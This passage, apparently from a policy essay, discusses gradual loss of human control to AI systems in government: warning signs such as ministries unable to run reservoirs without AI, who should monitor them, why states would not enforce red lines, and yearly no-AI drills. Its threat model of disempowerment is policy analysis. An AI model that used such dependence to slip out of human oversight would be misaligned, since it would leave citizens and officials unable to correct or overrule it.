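| Fewer people could refuse an illegal order | Number of officials, police and soldiers whose help the order would need | The country needs a smaller army |
| Elections change less | Election promises that ministers drop because of an AI's warning | The promises were impractical |
| People hand over personal judgments | Rates like those in *Who's in Charge?* | People want a second opinion |

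Each sign has a plausible innocent explanation, so an analyst would have to look for several appearing together. Better forecasts could explain why staff at the water ministry didn't override the AI, but not why none of them could run the reservoirs without it.

Someone outside the ministry should keep the list, because officials who have just bought an expensive system will prefer innocent explanations. A national audit office would be a natural choice. Intelligence agencies have more experience with warning lists, but their job is to watch foreign enemies, and asking them to monitor how citizens think and how elections turn out would create a new danger.

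The list would also miss things, because it depends on figures that most governments do not collect, and officials could game some of them by overruling the AI on trivial matters. Nobody knows what level of any sign is dangerous, because no country has gone through the whole process. For the first few years, the direction of change in each sign would be more informative than its level.

### Why no state would draw a red line

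A red line needs an act that can be blamed on another party and a response severe enough to deter it. Suppose a government declared that taxes on wages must never supply less than 20% of its revenue. If AI profits pushed the share down to 19%, the treasury would be richer and no citizen would be worse off that year. To respect the red line, the government would have to turn money away or raise taxes on workers, and a finance minister would be much more likely to lower the threshold instead.

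Governments have failed before to enforce a clear limit on something that changes gradually. The European Union requires its members to keep budget deficits below 3% of GDP. In 2003 France and Germany both exceeded the limit, and the EU's finance ministers suspended the proceedings against them. The limit was precise and everyone could see the violation, but the EU's two largest members did not want to enforce it against themselves.

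Other states would have even less reason to enforce a red line. A country whose citizens are losing influence may be growing richer and stronger, and its rivals would worry about its strength. If they responded at all, they would probably automate faster.

Smaller obligations might work better. If a ministry failed its yearly week without AI, the law could require it to train more staff before buying another system. This would be less disruptive than a halt, and nobody would have to decide whether the country as a whole had lost control. But a government that feared falling behind could still grant itself exemptions, particularly for the armed forces.

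Gradual loss of control can end in an event that everyone notices, as it did when the water ministry's new minister gave an order that nobody could safely carry out. A yearly drill would have revealed the problem earlier, in a wet winter, while some of the old analysts still worked there.
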